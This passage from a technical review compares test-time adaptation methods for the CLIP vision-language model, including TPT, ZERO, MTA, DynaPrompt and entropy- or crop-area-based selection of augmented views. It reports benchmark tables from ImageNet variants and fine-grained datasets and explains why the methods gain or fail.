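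| A-TPT | 62.67 | 51.69 | 76.98 | 47.53 | 59.72 | 63.16 |
| TPS | 64.01 | 58.44 | 79.30 | 50.28 | 63.01 | 65.17 |

In TTABC, TPT improves on unadapted CLIP by 2.7 points on the natural shifts, with the largest gain on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A. TPT's original paper reported a larger improvement, to 60.81%, but it used random crops and AdamW, whereas TTABC uses AugMix views and plain gradient descent. Switching from AugMix to simple crops and flips raised TPT's accuracy on ImageNet-A in TTABC from 52.03% to 53.77%, closing part of the gap to the original 54.77%. Accuracy on ImageNet-A also depends on the learning rate, ranging from 47.44% to 52.71% across the values Huang and colleagues tried.

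In the original tests, averaging over 80 handwritten prompts achieved well over half of TPT's improvement without any adaptation, raising CLIP's accuracy on the natural shifts from 57.20% to 59.42%. TPT still helps when the starting prompt is better. It raised accuracy from 59.28% to 62.83% when it started from a prompt that CoOp had learned from labelled ImageNet images.

In TTABC, DiffTPT did slightly worse than TPT on the natural shifts and about equally well on the fine-grained datasets. Feng and colleagues had reported an average improvement of 5.13% over TPT, but they tested on 1,000 randomly chosen images. TTABC used 32 generated images per test image instead of their 63, which may also have reduced the benefit.

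C-TPT was less accurate than unadapted CLIP in both averages, and A-TPT was less accurate than unadapted CLIP on the fine-grained datasets. Both methods were designed to improve calibration, which these scores don't measure, but the results suggest that improving calibration can reduce accuracy.

TPS was the most accurate method in TTABC on the natural shifts, 3.1 points above TPT. It again started from GPT-4 descriptions, while TPT started from "a photo of a", so the comparison overstates the benefit of moving the prototypes directly.

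The gains were smaller on the fine-grained datasets. TPT raised accuracy by about three points on scenes and on human actions, but changed it by less than 0.1 points on aircraft, pets and satellite images. TPS raised accuracy on textures from 44.39% to 54.31% but lowered it on pets from 88.20% to 80.68%. OnZeta, which estimates how common each class is from the images it has already processed, did best on these datasets, with 69.39%. Huang and colleagues argue that views of one image can't show how unfamiliar classes differ, whereas a method that keeps information from earlier images can gradually learn this.

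### What happens without resets?

TPT collapsed on the 7,500 photographs of ImageNet-A when Huang and colleagues kept each new prompt and continued tuning it on the next image, an approach that might have used information from earlier images. They then repeated the test with only views that CLIP had classified correctly. They used the true labels only to choose these views, and the loss was still the marginal entropy. In further runs, they replaced a fraction of the correct views with misclassified views of the same image. The table shows accuracy in percent.

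| Images | TPT without resets | Correct views only | 20% replaced | 50% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | 50.6 | 64.1 | 64.2 | 29.4 |
| 501–1,000 | 41.2 | 66.7 | 62.6 | 1.8 |
| 1,001–1,500 | 17.4 | 61.4 | 59.4 | 2.0 |
| 2,001–2,500 | 8.8 | 59.8 | 56.4 | 1.2 |
| 7,001–7,500 | 3.3 | 65.8 | 63.6 | 2.6 |

Continued tuning is therefore stable as long as most of the selected views are correct. The high accuracy with correct views is less informative, because each image's views were chosen partly using its label.

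Early errors lead to later ones because every image and every class shares the same prompt. Suppose TPT confidently mistakes a dog for a fox. The update changes the prompt so that CLIP is more likely to classify similar images as foxes, and the next image starts with this biased prompt. The filter then keeps the views with the most confident predictions under that prompt, so it is more likely to select views with the same error, which bias the prompt further. As with MEMO, the loss keeps falling, so it doesn't reveal the problem.

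Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *DynaPrompt*, call this prompt collapse. In their experiments, TPT's overall accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 54.77% with resets to 6.96% without them. When they used the labels to skip every update based on an incorrect prediction, accuracy rose to 59.38%. This result is better evidence that earlier images can help, because the labels only determined whether an update took place.

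To filter out bad prompts without labels, DynaPrompt keeps up to ten prompts and, for each image, tunes only those that pass two tests. A prompt must give a lower marginal entropy than "a photo of a", and its predictions must be at least as sensitive to changes in the image. DynaPrompt measures sensitivity by how much the probability of the class predicted for the original image drops, on average, in the selected views. A collapsed prompt gives nearly the same confident answer for every input, so it passes the entropy test but is likely to fail the sensitivity test. If no prompt passes both, DynaPrompt adds a fresh copy of "a photo of a" and, if it already has ten prompts, deletes the one that has gone unused for longest.

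DynaPrompt reached 56.17% on ImageNet-A, 1.4 points more than TPT with resets. Without the fresh copies, its accuracy fell to 30.74%. HisTPT, which also draws on past images, avoided the collapse in TTABC too, but its average of 57.07% on the natural shifts was no better than unadapted CLIP's.

Another option is to reset only occasionally. Huang and colleagues found that TPT's accuracy fell further as the interval between resets grew. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) studies when to reset in methods that adapt a model's layers over long streams of images. Mean accuracy ranged from 7.66% to 35.86% across different fixed intervals, and reached 38.32% when the method instead reset part of the model at signs of approaching collapse.

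## How do methods work that only combine predictions?

Some methods run CLIP on every view of an image and combine the results without changing the model, so they need no loss or gradient step. ZERO counts votes, VTE averages image vectors, and MTA finds the point where the image vectors are densest. They differ mainly in how strongly a single view can influence the answer.

### Logits, probabilities and votes

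There are three simple ways to combine predictions. Logit averaging takes the mean of each class's raw scores (logits) across the views. Probability averaging, which plain averaging uses, converts each view's logits into probabilities and then takes the mean. Voting keeps only each view's top class and counts how often each class occurs.

These rules can give three different answers. Suppose three views of the dim photograph of the dog have the logits in the first three rows:

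| | Dog | Fox | Cat | Top class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | Fox |
| View 2 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.0 | Fox |
| View 3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 | Cat |
| Mean logit | 2.00 | 1.43 | 1.83 | Dog |
| Mean probability | 0.323 | 0.314 | 0.363 | Cat |
| Votes | 0 | 2 | 1 | Fox |

Voting gives every view the same weight, so two views that barely prefer fox outweigh one that clearly prefers cat. Probability averaging gives more influence to confident views, and the third view assigns cat a probability of 0.80, while the first two assign fox only 0.47 and 0.45. In logit averaging, dog wins because it comes second in all three views and the third view's very low logit for fox rules fox out. A single view can add at most one to a class's total probability, but logits are unbounded, so an extreme view can dominate a logit average.

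Changing the temperature can make probability averaging act like either of the other two rules. At a very low temperature, each view's top class has a probability of almost one, so probability averaging becomes voting. At a very high temperature, the probabilities are almost linear in the logits, so probability averaging ranks the classes in the same order as logit averaging. In the example, the averaged probabilities favour fox at a temperature of 0.1, cat at 1 and dog at 5.

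With other logits, a different rule would have identified the dog, so the best rule depends on the model and the views. *StableTTA* (Li, Cheng and Gu, 2026) describes a similar case in which all three rules disagree, and reports that logit averaging is generally the most effective when one model classifies several views. But the difference can be negligible. *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (2026) tested flips and rotations of tissue images and found that the average gains from logit and probability averaging were within 0.01 points of each other.

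Calibration also affects how the averaging methods compare. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) combines different models instead of views. Logit averaging was the most accurate method and probability averaging the least, but calibrating each model first reduced the difference in accuracy.

*Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares voting with probability averaging for each word or word fragment that a model generates. Voting did worse, which the paper attributes to votes discarding useful information about confidence. Voting therefore makes most sense where confidence is misleading, as Farina and colleagues argue it is for CLIP's predictions on augmented views.

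### ZERO gives each confident view one vote

ZERO classifies an image in five steps:

1. **Make views.** Create 63 random crops and flips, and add the original image.
2. **Predict.** Run the image encoder on all 64 views and compute their logits from stored class prototypes.
3. **Filter.** Keep the set $S$ of views with the lowest entropy at CLIP's usual temperature.
4. **Set the temperature to zero.** Each remaining view now gives its top class a probability of one.
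5. **Add up.** Choose the class with the highest total, which is the class with the most votes.

With $z_{i,k}$ for the logit of class $k$ in view $i$, the answer is

$$\hat y = \arg\max_c \sum_{i \in S} \mathbf{1}\big[c = \arg\max_k z_{i,k}\big]$$

The filter must come before the temperature change. At zero temperature every prediction has zero entropy, so the filter could not rank the views.

Farina and colleagues keep 30% of the views, or about 19 of 64, a share they chose using ImageNet's validation images. Keeping 10%, as TPT does, leaves only six votes, so two classes can easily tie at three each. ZERO goes through the remaining views in order of confidence, highest first, until one breaks the tie. Farina and colleagues also tried six other tie-breaking rules, including a random choice, and found no consistent difference.

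### Why leave out the gradient step?

ZERO is based on the claim that minimising the marginal entropy rarely changes the top class of the averaged prediction. If so, finding that class doesn't require training the prompt.

Farina and colleagues support this with a proposition. Let $\hat c$ be the top class of the averaged prediction $\bar p$ over $N$ views, and let $\delta_i$ be the amount by which the update lowers the probability of $\hat c$ in view $i$. If the update minimises the entropy completely, $\hat c$ remains the top class whenever

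$$\bar p(\hat c) > \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_i$$

The condition means that $\hat c$ still has some probability after the update. Complete minimisation puts all the probability on a single class, so that class must be $\hat c$.

The assumption of complete minimisation is much stronger than the condition on $\delta_i$. With finite logits, softmax gives every class a positive probability, so $\hat c$ always keeps some probability but the entropy never reaches zero. TPT's single step usually ends far from zero entropy, so the proposition doesn't guarantee anything about the updates TPT makes.

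The experiments are more convincing. Farina and colleagues compared the top class of the averaged prediction before and after TPT's update. It was the same for 95.7% of ImageNet images, and for between 91.2% and 96.8% of images in the four natural-shift datasets. It changed mostly for images whose averaged prediction was uncertain, but even among the most uncertain tenth of ImageNet images, it stayed the same for more than 82%.

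Sukumar and Thayasiyam's explanation is that the confidence filter keeps the views that contribute least to the gradient. Within a view, the loss pushes two classes apart with a strength proportional to the product of their probabilities. This product is 0.25 if the view gives each class a probability of 0.5, but only about 0.01 if it gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Sukumar and Thayasiyam also measured each stage separately and found almost no gain from the gradient step.

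ZERO and TPT can still give different answers. TPT uses the new prompt to classify the original image, while ZERO chooses the class predicted for most of the selected views. ZERO is better only if this vote is more accurate than the prediction for the original image.

### Why should many views be more accurate than one image?

Farina and colleagues base their argument on the Condorcet jury theorem, a result about majority votes. Suppose there are two classes, every view keeps the correct label, and the model misclassifies each view with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. The probability that a majority of the $N$ views is wrong is

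$$P_{\text{wrong}} = \sum_{k=\lfloor N/2 \rfloor + 1}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\,\varepsilon^k (1-\varepsilon)^{N-k}$$

With two classes, voting helps only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong on each view. If it is wrong on 30% of views, a vote among three views is wrong 21.6% of the time, and a vote among 19 is wrong 3.3% of the time. But if it is wrong on 60% of views, a vote among three is wrong 64.8% of the time. With many classes, the correct one can win with fewer than half of the votes if the errors are spread over several others.

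To extend the formula from votes to averaged probabilities, Farina and colleagues assume that the model is well calibrated, so that a class with more correct votes also tends to have a higher averaged probability. They conclude that the averaged prediction has a lower error than a single prediction.

They also prove that, for losses such as the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, the loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average loss of the views, even if the views aren't independent. This doesn't guarantee that averaging makes the top class correct more often. Suppose an image shows a dog, and three views give dog probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, with the rest going to fox. Two of the three views are right, but the average for dog is 0.43, so the averaged prediction is wrong. The inequality also compares the averaged prediction with a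 typical view, not with the original image, which may be easier to classify than a typical crop.

To test the argument, Farina and colleagues averaged CLIP's predictions over different images with the same label. On ImageNet and all four natural-shift datasets, the error of this average was lower than CLIP's error on individual images. But photographs of different dogs have much less in common than crops of one photograph, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit remains for views of the same image. Farina and colleagues acknowledge that such views are not fully independent, since they come from the same source and often overlap, and they rely on random cropping to make the views diverse enough.

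### Why are the views overconfident?

Farina and colleagues found that CLIP's confidence was much less reliable on views than on original images. They made 64 views of each image, kept the six most confident, and measured the expected calibration error, in percent:

| Dataset | Original images | Selected views |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.9 | 13.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 3.0 | 15.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 8.3 | 22.2 |
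| ImageNet-R | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 4.9 | 20.2 |

CLIP was about as accurate on the selected views as on the original images, or more accurate. The calibration error rose because its confidence increased more than its accuracy. The same happened with versions of CLIP trained on a different collection of images and texts.

Setting the temperature to zero keeps this excess confidence from affecting the count. A view that gives fox a probability of 0.99 and a view that gives dog 0.6 each get one vote. In the earlier case with dog probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, voting picks dog, while averaging the probabilities picks fox.

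The paper attributes the overconfidence to the augmentations, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. The confidence filter selects the views on which CLIP is most confident, and this alone raises the average confidence. A comparison with unfiltered views would show how much of the increase comes from cropping and how much from selection.

ZERO still uses confidence to select which views' predictions to combine, so it can keep a confidently classified crop of carpet and discard a crop that shows the dog.

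### When most views share an error

Voting cannot correct an error that most of the selected views share. Farina and colleagues found an example in EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images. CLIP classified the three crops it was most confident about in a forest image as a highway or road, with confidences between 0.73 and 0.76. The three crops looked almost alike, so the second and third added little information.

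On EuroSAT, CLIP's accuracy was 42.0% on the original images but only 35.2% on the selected views. ZERO's accuracy was 34.3%. With the stricter 10% filter it was 39.6%, still below unadapted CLIP's accuracy on the original images.

Across nine other datasets, ZERO also helped less the more accuracy CLIP lost when it classified views instead of originals, with a rank correlation of −0.95. For human actions, CLIP was 0.5 points more accurate on the views, and ZERO improved on unadapted CLIP by 2.5 points. For pet breeds, CLIP was 2.1 points less accurate on the views, and ZERO lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. Farina and colleagues suggest that zooming in helps when it lets CLIP read a car's brand or an airline's name, and hurts when a crop cuts off a distinctive part, such as the stem of a flower.

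### VTE averages the image vectors

One can also combine the views before computing any class scores. Döbler, Marsden and colleagues (2024), in *A Lost Opportunity for Vision-Language Models*, do this in a method called VTE, short for vision-text-space ensemble. VTE makes 64 views and keeps the most confident 10%, like TPT, but then averages the image vectors $v_i$ of the selected views. It compares this average with class prototypes $\bar t_c$ that are themselves averages over many prompts:

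$$\bar v = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} v_i, \qquad \hat y = \arg\max_c \cos(\bar t_c, \bar v)$$

If all the image vectors have length one, VTE chooses the same class as logit averaging over the same views and prototypes. The averaged vector's similarity to a prototype is then the average of the views' similarities, multiplied by a factor that is the same for every class. For the three views in the earlier example, VTE would therefore predict dog, while ZERO would predict fox.

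In tests by Döbler and colleagues, VTE raised average accuracy on the four natural-shift datasets to 64.6%, about five points higher than the same prompts without extra views. On ten other datasets, the average gain was only 0.3 points. VTE also outperformed TPT on the natural shifts, but part of that lead came from its prompts, since TPT started from "a photo of a".

### MTA finds the densest point

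Zanella and Ben Ayed (2024), in *On the test-time zero-shot generalization of vision-language models*, point out that a mean is sensitive to outliers. Suppose the vectors of three good crops lie at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 on a line, and the vector of a carpet crop lies at 1.5. The mean is 0.45, far from all four, while the densest point is near 0.1. Their method, MTA, searches for this densest point, or mode, among the image vectors. It is based on MeanShift, an older algorithm that repeatedly moves a point towards nearby vectors.

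MTA gives each view a weight $y_i$, called its inlierness score, and finds these weights together with the mode $m$:

1. Start with $m$ at the vector of the original image, and measure how close each view is to it with $K_i = \exp(-\lVert v_i - m\rVert^2/h_i^2)$. The width $h_i$ depends on the distances from view $i$ to the nearest 30% of the other views.
2. Update the weights, which always add up to one:
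$$y_i \propto \exp\Big(\frac{K_i + \lambda\sum_j w_{ij}\,y_j}{\lambda_y}\Big), \qquad w_{ij} = \sum_c p_i(c)\,p_j(c)$$
3. Move the mode to the weighted average of the image vectors:
$$m \leftarrow \frac{\sum_i y_i K_i v_i}{\sum_i y_i K_i}$$
4. Repeat the updates until they settle, then choose the class whose prototype is most similar to $m$.

A view gets a high weight if it lies close to the mode or if its prediction resembles those of other highly weighted views. Zanella and Ben Ayed use $\lambda = 4$ and $\lambda_y = 0.2$ for every dataset and version of CLIP.

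MTA has no confidence filter, but confidence still affects the weights through $w_{ij}$. If two views each have a predicted probability of 0.9 for dog and 0.05 for each of the other two classes, $w_{ij}$ is 0.815. It falls to 0.333 if both predictions are evenly split among the three classes, and to 0.093 if one view has 0.9 for dog and the other has 0.9 for fox. Views with confident, matching predictions therefore receive higher weights, even when the model makes the same confident error on most views.

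The weights are essential. Over 15 datasets, CLIP's average accuracy was 62.09%. Ordinary MeanShift, which weights all views equally, lowered it to 59.93%. MeanShift with TPT's 10% filter reached 63.27%, and MTA reached 64.14%. When Zanella and Ben Ayed computed $w_{ij}$ from the similarity of the image vectors instead of the predictions, accuracy fell to 63.15%. The densest group of views is thus not necessarily the most useful, and the class predictions help identify better views.

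### How accurate are ZERO and MTA today?

The original papers reported that both methods were more accurate than TPT on natural shifts. Farina and colleagues found the largest difference on ImageNet-A, where ZERO reached 59.61% and TPT 54.77%. Their reported average of 63.74% for ZERO includes ImageNet itself. Over the four natural-shift datasets alone, ZERO averages 62.35% and TPT 60.81%. With prototypes averaged over seven prompt templates, ZERO's average rises to 64.83%.

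The controlled comparison by Huang and colleagues shows smaller gains. The table gives accuracy in percent on TTABC, again with CLIP ViT-B/16.

| Method | V2 | A | R | Sketch | Natural-shift average | Fine-grained average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | 60.86 | 47.87 | 73.98 | 46.08 | 57.20 | 63.76 |
| TPT | 63.06 | 52.12 | 76.52 | 47.94 | 59.91 | 64.99 |
| ZERO | 63.26 | 56.08 | 76.67 | 47.72 | 60.93 | 64.11 |
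| MTA | 63.17 | 54.65 | 76.88 | 48.36 | 60.77 | 64.86 |

ZERO improves on unadapted CLIP by 3.7 points on the natural shifts. It beats TPT by one point, almost entirely because of ImageNet-A. As with TPT, TTABC's AugMix views may explain some of the difference between these results and ZERO's original ones, which used only crops and flips. Huang and colleagues didn't test this for ZERO, but switching from crops and flips to AugMix lowered TPS's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 62.00% to 58.47%.

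The difference of 0.16 points between ZERO and MTA is too small to favour either. The order reverses with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, where MTA reaches 43.24% and ZERO 42.86%. On the fine-grained datasets, both methods are slightly less accurate than TPT, and ZERO gains only 0.35 points over unadapted CLIP. On the satellite images of EuroSAT, ZERO reaches only 37.20%, compared with 42.02% for unadapted CLIP. MTA reaches 42.49% on this dataset in TTABC, but in its original paper it scored 38.71%, below the 42.01% reported there for unadapted CLIP.

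## Does the gain come from the gradient step, the averaging or the choice of views?

Most of the gain comes from choosing which views to use. Methods such as TPT and ZERO select views and aggregate the predictions on them, and TPT also takes a gradient step. Comparing complete methods can't show how much each stage contributes, because they usually differ in several respects. Sukumar and Thayasiyam therefore varied one stage at a time with CLIP, using the same views throughout.

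### Three stages measured separately

On ImageNet-A, selecting views accounted for 18.94 percentage points of accuracy, aggregating them for 2.13 and the gradient step for −0.03. A paired statistical test found no difference between taking the step and omitting it. Alternative pooling rules added at most 0.20 points.

Standard entropy selection reached 59.6% on ImageNet-A in this audit, 18.94 points more than combining all the views. This implies an accuracy of about 41% without selection, which is lower than the 47.87% CLIP achieves on the original images alone. Combining all the views does more harm than good because many random crops of a difficult photograph miss the object. With selection, the net gain over CLIP without views is about 12 points.

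### Why a fully confident view doesn't affect the update

To explain why the gradient step does so little, Sukumar and Thayasiyam rewrite the gradient of the marginal entropy as a sum over pairs of classes. For class $c$ in view $i$, the direction that lowers the loss is

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_{i,c}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k} p_i(c)\,p_i(k)\,\log\frac{\bar p(c)}{\bar p(k)}$$

Each pair contributes the product of two factors. The first, $p_i(c)\,p_i(k)$, is large only if the prediction for view $i$ gives substantial probability to both classes. The second, the logarithm, is positive if $c$ has a higher averaged probability than $k$ and negative if it has a lower one. The step therefore moves predictions that are split between the two classes towards the class with the higher averaged probability.

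In the earlier example of the dim photograph, the model gives dog a probability of 0.665 on the whole picture, and the push towards dog is 0.197. On the close crop of the head, the probability rises to 0.867 and the push falls to 0.092. If the probability were one, the push on every logit would be zero and the view would contribute nothing to the update. This holds whichever parameters the method tunes, because the chain rule multiplies these zeros by the effect of the parameters on the logits. The confidence filter therefore keeps the views with the least influence on the gradient.

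The formula makes the result plausible but doesn't prove that the step is useless. TPT's optimiser, AdamW, moves all 2,048 prompt numbers by about the same amount, although a few have much larger gradients than the rest. Sukumar and Thayasiyam found that the resulting update was almost perpendicular to the direction of steepest descent, with a cosine similarity of 0.028. Individual logits moved in the direction given by the formula only 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

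### Why more gradient steps still help TPT

Huang and colleagues found that additional gradient steps do improve TPT. The table shows accuracy in percent on ImageNet-A in their benchmark, TTABC:

| Gradient steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 52.03 | 53.69 | 54.20 | 54.91 | 55.96 | 56.11 |
| TPS | 58.47 | 58.87 | 59.07 | 59.16 | 59.17 | 59.21 |

TPT gained 4.1 points from 19 extra steps but took about 15 times as long to run. TPS, which shifts the class prototypes directly, gained less than a point. Shu and colleagues had found no significant improvement beyond two steps, but they used the ResNet-50 version of CLIP and averaged over several datasets.

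The audit and TTABC probably disagree because they evaluate different predictions. TPT classifies the original image with the adjusted prompt, so the views can affect its answer only through the gradient step. Without that step, TPT is unadapted CLIP, which has an accuracy of 47.87%. The audit evaluates the averaged prediction, which benefits from the selected views even before a gradient step. TPT doesn't answer with this average, although Sukumar and Thayasiyam say that the methods do.

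Two other results from TTABC fit this explanation. TPT with a very small learning rate of 0.0001 had an accuracy of 48.09%, barely above unadapted CLIP. ZERO, which takes no gradient step and uses a vote over the predictions for the selected views, reached 56.08%, almost the same as TPT after 20 steps. The extra steps may therefore be a slow way to make the prediction for the original image agree with the predictions for the views.

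This reconciliation is an inference, although Farina and colleagues make a related argument. They reason that TPT's error rate should be at least as high as that of the averaged prediction, if the assumptions of calibration and independence discussed earlier hold. The comparison with ZERO is also imperfect, since ZERO keeps 30% of the views in TTABC and TPT keeps 10%. A direct test would use the same views and record the averaged prediction and the prediction for the original image after every step.

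Sukumar and Thayasiyam tried MEMO's gradient step with two groups of parameters and nine learning rates spanning four orders of magnitude, and it never improved the averaged prediction. This doesn't contradict MEMO's reported gains, because MEMO also answers from the original image. Sukumar and Thayasiyam recommend removing the gradient step to save compute, but for TPT or MEMO that makes sense only if the method then answers with the averaged prediction.

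### How much does the confidence filter add?

Huang and colleagues also varied the share of views that the filter keeps. They ranked the views either by entropy or by maximum probability, the probability of the view's top class. The table again shows accuracy in percent on ImageNet-A, with one gradient step:

| Method and ranking | All views | 75% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPT, entropy | 49.07 | 49.65 | 50.24 | 51.55 | 52.03 |
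| TPT, maximum probability | 49.07 | 49.55 | 50.16 | 51.00 | 51.72 |
| TPS, entropy | 50.75 | 52.12 | 54.51 | 57.17 | 58.47 |
| TPS, maximum probability | 50.75 | 51.72 | 53.23 | 55.61 | 56.89 |

Stricter filtering helped throughout this range, and filtering by entropy worked slightly better than filtering by maximum probability. The filter added 3.0 points to TPT and 7.7 to TPS, while selection added 18.94 points in the audit. The gains may again differ because of how the methods produce their predictions. An uninformative crop can harm TPT's prediction only by changing the prompt, but it counts directly towards an averaged prediction.

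The filter helps less on other datasets. In Shu and colleagues' tests with ResNet-50, it added 3.02 points on ImageNet-A but only 0.43 on ImageNet and 0.78 on ImageNet-Sketch. Keeping the top 10% of views gave the highest average accuracy in those tests too.

Huang and colleagues argue that entropy works because it is closely related to correctness. Across batches of images, entropy had a correlation of −0.929 with accuracy, so CLIP tends to be more accurate on batches where it is more confident. It doesn't follow that, among 64 views of one difficult image, CLIP correctly classifies the views it is most confident about.

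### Can entropy find the right views?

A better choice of views can correct an error only if CLIP classifies at least one view correctly. Sukumar and Thayasiyam call an error in the averaged prediction reducible if it meets this condition, and they found that 49% to 73% of errors were reducible.

To estimate how much accuracy could improve with better selection of views, they replaced the usual selection with an oracle that keeps the same number of views but uses the true labels to choose them. The oracle raised accuracy from 61.5% to 83.4% on ImageNet-A and from 77.8% to 90.2% on ImageNet-R. Across the datasets and versions of CLIP they tested, the gain ranged from 12.4 to 26.8 points. A practical method is unlikely to achieve the full gain, because CLIP may classify one of 64 random crops correctly by luck, and without the label there may be no way to tell that crop from the others.

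They then measured how well entropy ranks the views of an image, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct view has lower entropy than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose two correct views of the dog have entropies of 0.4 and 0.9, and two incorrect views have 0.6 and 1.0. The correct view has lower entropy in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random ranking averages 0.5.

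| Score | Images | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | All | 0.788 | 0.738 |
| Entropy | Reducible errors | 0.503 | 0.501 |
| Image-vector statistics | Reducible errors | 0.454 | 0.468 |

Entropy ranks views well over all images but no better than chance on reducible errors, where a better ranking could change the answer. The image-vector statistics measure how central a view's vector is among the views and how similar it is to the original image's vector. They did worse than chance, so more typical views were slightly less likely to be correct. Sukumar and Thayasiyam didn't test MTA, which also favours views in dense regions but takes their predictions into account.

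The definition of a reducible error could by itself lower the AUC, because when the averaged prediction is wrong, the confident views that went into it are probably wrong too. To address this, Sukumar and Thayasiyam randomly split each image's 64 views into two halves, used the first to decide whether the image was a reducible error, and computed the AUC only on the second. The values in the table come from this split-half control and differ by at most 0.003 from those computed without it in all 12 combinations of dataset and CLIP version.

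The control rules out an effect of which crops fell into the first half. It can't remove what the two halves have in common, since both show the same image. If CLIP confidently mistakes a dog for a fox in one half, it will probably do so in the other. The finding is therefore only that entropy can't identify the exceptions on images where the confident views are often wrong. Entropy may still be useful for choosing views on other images.

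Even on reducible errors, entropy selection was slightly better than chance. The table shows accuracy on these images, again measured on the second half of the views:

| Choice of views | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 17.17% |
| Lowest entropy | 20.15% |
| True labels (oracle) | 84.03% |

Random selection gets some of these images right because the error was defined on the other half of the views. Selection by entropy beat random selection by 2.98 points (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 4.72), about 4.5% of what the oracle gained. An AUC near 0.5 is compatible with a small advantage because the AUC covers the whole ranking, while selection uses only the top of it. Sukumar and Thayasiyam had originally concluded that entropy was uninformative on these images but withdrew that claim after this test.

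### What confidence scores leave out

Maximum probability and the gap between the top two classes, like entropy, don't distinguish a confident prediction of dog from an equally confident prediction of fox.

Sukumar and Thayasiyam measured how much this limitation reduces accuracy by training two versions of a model to predict the probability each view gives to the true class. One version received each view's class probabilities sorted by size, and the other received the same probabilities in a fixed order of classes. Selecting views with the fixed-order version was more accurate in all 40 combinations of dataset and image encoder, by 8.60 points on average.

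Knowing the classes therefore helps, but this experiment doesn't provide a method for unlabelled images, because both versions learned from labels. Even the second version closed only 21.7% of the gap to the oracle, compared with 8.4% for the best model without class information.

Simply favoring views that disagree with the averaged prediction doesn't solve the problem either. An oracle limited to those views reached 55.67%, while one limited to a random half of the views reached 59.73%.

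### Preferring larger crops

The program that makes the views already knows how much of the original image each crop covers. Sukumar and Thayasiyam used this area as a second signal. They ranked each image's views once by confidence and once by crop area, and combined the two ranks:

$$\text{score}_i = (1-\omega)\,r_i^{\text{confidence}} + \omega\,r_i^{\text{area}}$$

A higher rank $r$ is better, and the weight $\omega$ lies between zero and one. At $\omega = 0$ this is ordinary entropy selection. With a larger $\omega$, a small crop of carpet is less likely to be selected just because CLIP classifies it confidently.

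The next table compares this rule with the usual Shannon entropy and with Tsallis entropy of order 0.5, which gives more weight to improbable classes. The figures for unadapted CLIP come from TTABC and cover the full test sets, while the audit used 2,000 images from each, so small differences from the first column mean little.

| Dataset | Unadapted CLIP | Shannon entropy | Tsallis entropy | With crop area |
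|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 47.9 | 59.6 | 60.8 | 59.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 74.0 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 78.7 |
| Pets | 88.2 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 88.8 |
| Satellite images | 42.0 | 39.4 | 40.2 | 42.5 |
| Textures | 44.4 | 45.9 | 46.2 | 45.1 |
| Average of 15 datasets | 62.2 | 63.2 | 63.6 | 64.2 |

Adding crop area raised average accuracy from 63.2% to 64.2%. Accuracy improved on 14 of the 15 datasets, with statistically significant gains on seven, and fell only on textures. The largest gains came on satellite images and pets, where entropy selection had lowered accuracy. Large crops resemble the original image, so much of the benefit there may come from avoiding harmful zooming. On ImageNet-A, where zooming in helps most, adding crop area raised accuracy by only 0.3 points.

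Sukumar and Thayasiyam tested two other explanations for the gain and rejected both. Their comparison somewhat favours their rule, because they tuned both $\omega$ and the number of views to keep but left entropy selection at its standard settings. They tuned and scored on separate images, but part of the gain may still come from keeping a different number of views.

Combining crop area with a better confidence score also adds little. Crop area and Tsallis entropy together gained 1.11 points over Shannon entropy, less than the 1.81 points expected from adding their separate gains. In a stricter test, the combination failed to beat the better of its two parts in all eight attempts.

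The AUC of crop area on reducible errors was only 0.510 on average, but it varied between datasets and predicted where the rule would help, with a rank correlation of 0.949. Computing the AUC requires knowing which views are correct, so someone with only unlabelled images can't use it, although Sukumar and Thayasiyam describe this as a label-free way to predict the gain.

### Comparing views with class descriptions

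Choi and Kim (2026), in *Dual-Modality Anchor-Guided Filtering for Test-time Prompt Tuning*, bring in information from outside the image. Their method selects views in three steps:

1. **Describe the classes.** A language model writes several descriptions of each class in advance. For each test image, the method averages their text vectors, giving more weight to descriptions that fit the image. The result is the text anchor of the class.
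2. **Compare the views with the text anchors.** Each view gets a score that combines its confidence with its similarity to the closest anchor. The method keeps the top 10%.
3. **Compare the views with earlier images.** The method also keeps a running average of selected image vectors for each predicted class. It scores the views against these image anchors, keeps the top 5%, and combines them with the first selection, which leaves six to nine views.

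The similarity adds information that confidence lacks, because softmax depends only on the differences between similarities. CLIP can therefore assign high confidence to a crop that resembles none of the classes.

Choi and Kim tested this selection within TPT, without the other parts of their method. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Selection within TPT | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Natural-shift average |
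|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.12 | 75.54 | 59.03 |
| Entropy and similarity to the original image | 53.67 | 77.00 | 60.51 |
| Entropy | 54.77 | 77.06 | 60.81 |
| Anchors | 56.83 | 79.07 | 62.37 |

Adding anchors to entropy selection gained 1.6 points on the natural shifts, nearly as much as entropy selection had gained over no selection. Using similarity to the original image didn't help, which fits the low AUC of the image-vector statistics in the audit.

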